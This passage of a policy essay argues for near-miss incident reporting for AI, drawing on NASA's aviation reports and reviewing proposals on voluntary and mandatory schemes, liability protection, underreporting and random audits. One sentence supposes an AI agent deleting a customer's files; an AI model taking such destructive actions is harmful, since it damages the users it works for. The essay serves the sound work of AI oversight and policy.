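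Near-miss reports can teach us about failures that a count of collisions would leave out. One report describes a Boeing 757 flight near Atlanta in March 2008. A controller gave the crew a new arrival route at short notice, and when they entered it, the flight computer dropped several altitude limits. The crew didn't notice, and the plane descended too early. The controller saw this and stopped the descent at 11,000 feet, above another aircraft at 10,000. Other pilots described altitudes they had entered disappearing after a change of runway.

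But NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. *Altitude Deviations* (2008), the NASA collection that includes the Atlanta report, explains that the several thousand altitude errors reported each year might be over half of the total or only a small fraction. One area may appear to have more near collisions than another just because its pilots are more willing to report them. NASA is confident only that the reports give a minimum for the true number.

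Of the collection's 50 reports, for example, 21 concern departures from Teterboro, a New Jersey airport used mainly by private jets. Many of the 21 describe crews climbing past the same 1,500-foot limit, which is strong evidence that something about the departure procedure was confusing. The reports don't show that 42% of altitude errors happened at Teterboro.

Trends have the same problem. Reports to another voluntary programme, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, fell during 2025. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that winter weather might have raised the earlier numbers, but it also cautioned that employees may have taken part less (AIN, 2025).

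NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* presents confidential reports as a complement to statistical and monitoring data. A similar system for AI would likewise be good at finding hazards, but estimating rates would also require something like a random audit.

### Proposals for AI

Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in 2023 that AI developers and the organisations using their systems report near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme modelled on aviation's. His main argument is that records based on news stories come too late, because they cover harm that has already happened.

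In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) prefer a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. They note that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. They also want an independent agency to investigate serious cases, and suggest collecting some technical data automatically, which could avoid relying on people to report it. However, they describe an incident as an event in which somebody experienced harm, so a system that kept to that definition would leave out near misses no matter how many people could report to it. Their follow-up, *AI Incidents* (2025), sets out what a mandatory report should contain.

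Wei and Heim studied nine industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They suggest letting employees, users and outsiders report near misses, usually voluntarily and without punishment. They also warn that few systems work well both for learning from failures and for holding companies responsible for them, because people stop volunteering information that may lead to a fine. Separate systems for the two purposes may work better.

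GovAI recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. Current laws mostly apply only after serious harm, and GovAI also wants these laws to cover events during training, testing and internal use. It further recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an action to the agent that took it, both of which would directly help with audits.

Better forms could collect some of the information missing from existing records, such as how safeguards performed. The model form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the system's autonomy and for any safeguards relevant to the incident. A field for the number of similar runs would be a useful addition.

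Some leading developers already share information with each other, but their agreement covers national security and public safety risks, such as chemical weapons and advanced hacking. It probably wouldn't cover a case where an agent deletes a customer's files and somebody then restores them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear.

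### Objections to near-miss reporting

Supporters of near-miss reporting often quote doubtful ratios to show that near misses vastly outnumber accidents. Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm, or fewer than five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Applied to AIR's 87 harmful failures, the first ratio implies up to about 26,000 near misses and the second about 400. Neither ratio comes from AI data, and the hospital study counted only incidents that staff had reported. Near misses are worth collecting even without a precise ratio, as the Atlanta report was useful regardless of how many similar events there were.

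A more practical worry is that reviewers could be overwhelmed by trivial mistakes, because AI systems have far more users than there are pilots. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter, adds that many reports only remind people of hazards they already understand, and that the money might do more good elsewhere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that regulators can target the requirements, adjust them over time and ask for less paperwork when an event is less severe. Estimating rates also wouldn't require a company to send every near miss, since a random sample would be cheaper and more informative.

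Companies also fear that reports will be used against them in court. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in lawsuits. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends "safe harbors", which shield companies from liability arising from their participation, and GovAI suggests trying them in a pilot. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks progress on safety data will stay stalled unless companies get their lawyers and engineers to work more closely together.

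Legal protection may not be enough. The US railway regulator copied ASRS, with NASA again handling the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim see reasons to expect similar trouble with AI, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI workers have almost no unions.

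Companies that take part may still use gaps in the rules to avoid reporting. When US car-safety requirements were unclear, manufacturers told regulators that certain defects were unrelated to safety, and one later recalled cars for those same defects. Some state laws didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies didn't report it even when the thieves had also taken the key. A firm that fears lawsuits may also keep fewer records. Clear definitions and a duty to preserve data would help with all of these problems.

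Random audits would also help, because they can measure how much a company leaves out. Suppose a company reports 500 near misses in a year, and independent auditors find 40 in a random sample of its logs, eight of which the company had reported. The company's recording probability is then about 20%, and the true total is about 500/0.2, or 2,500. Because the audit is small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 1,400 to 4,800, but even the lower figure is nearly three times what the company reported.
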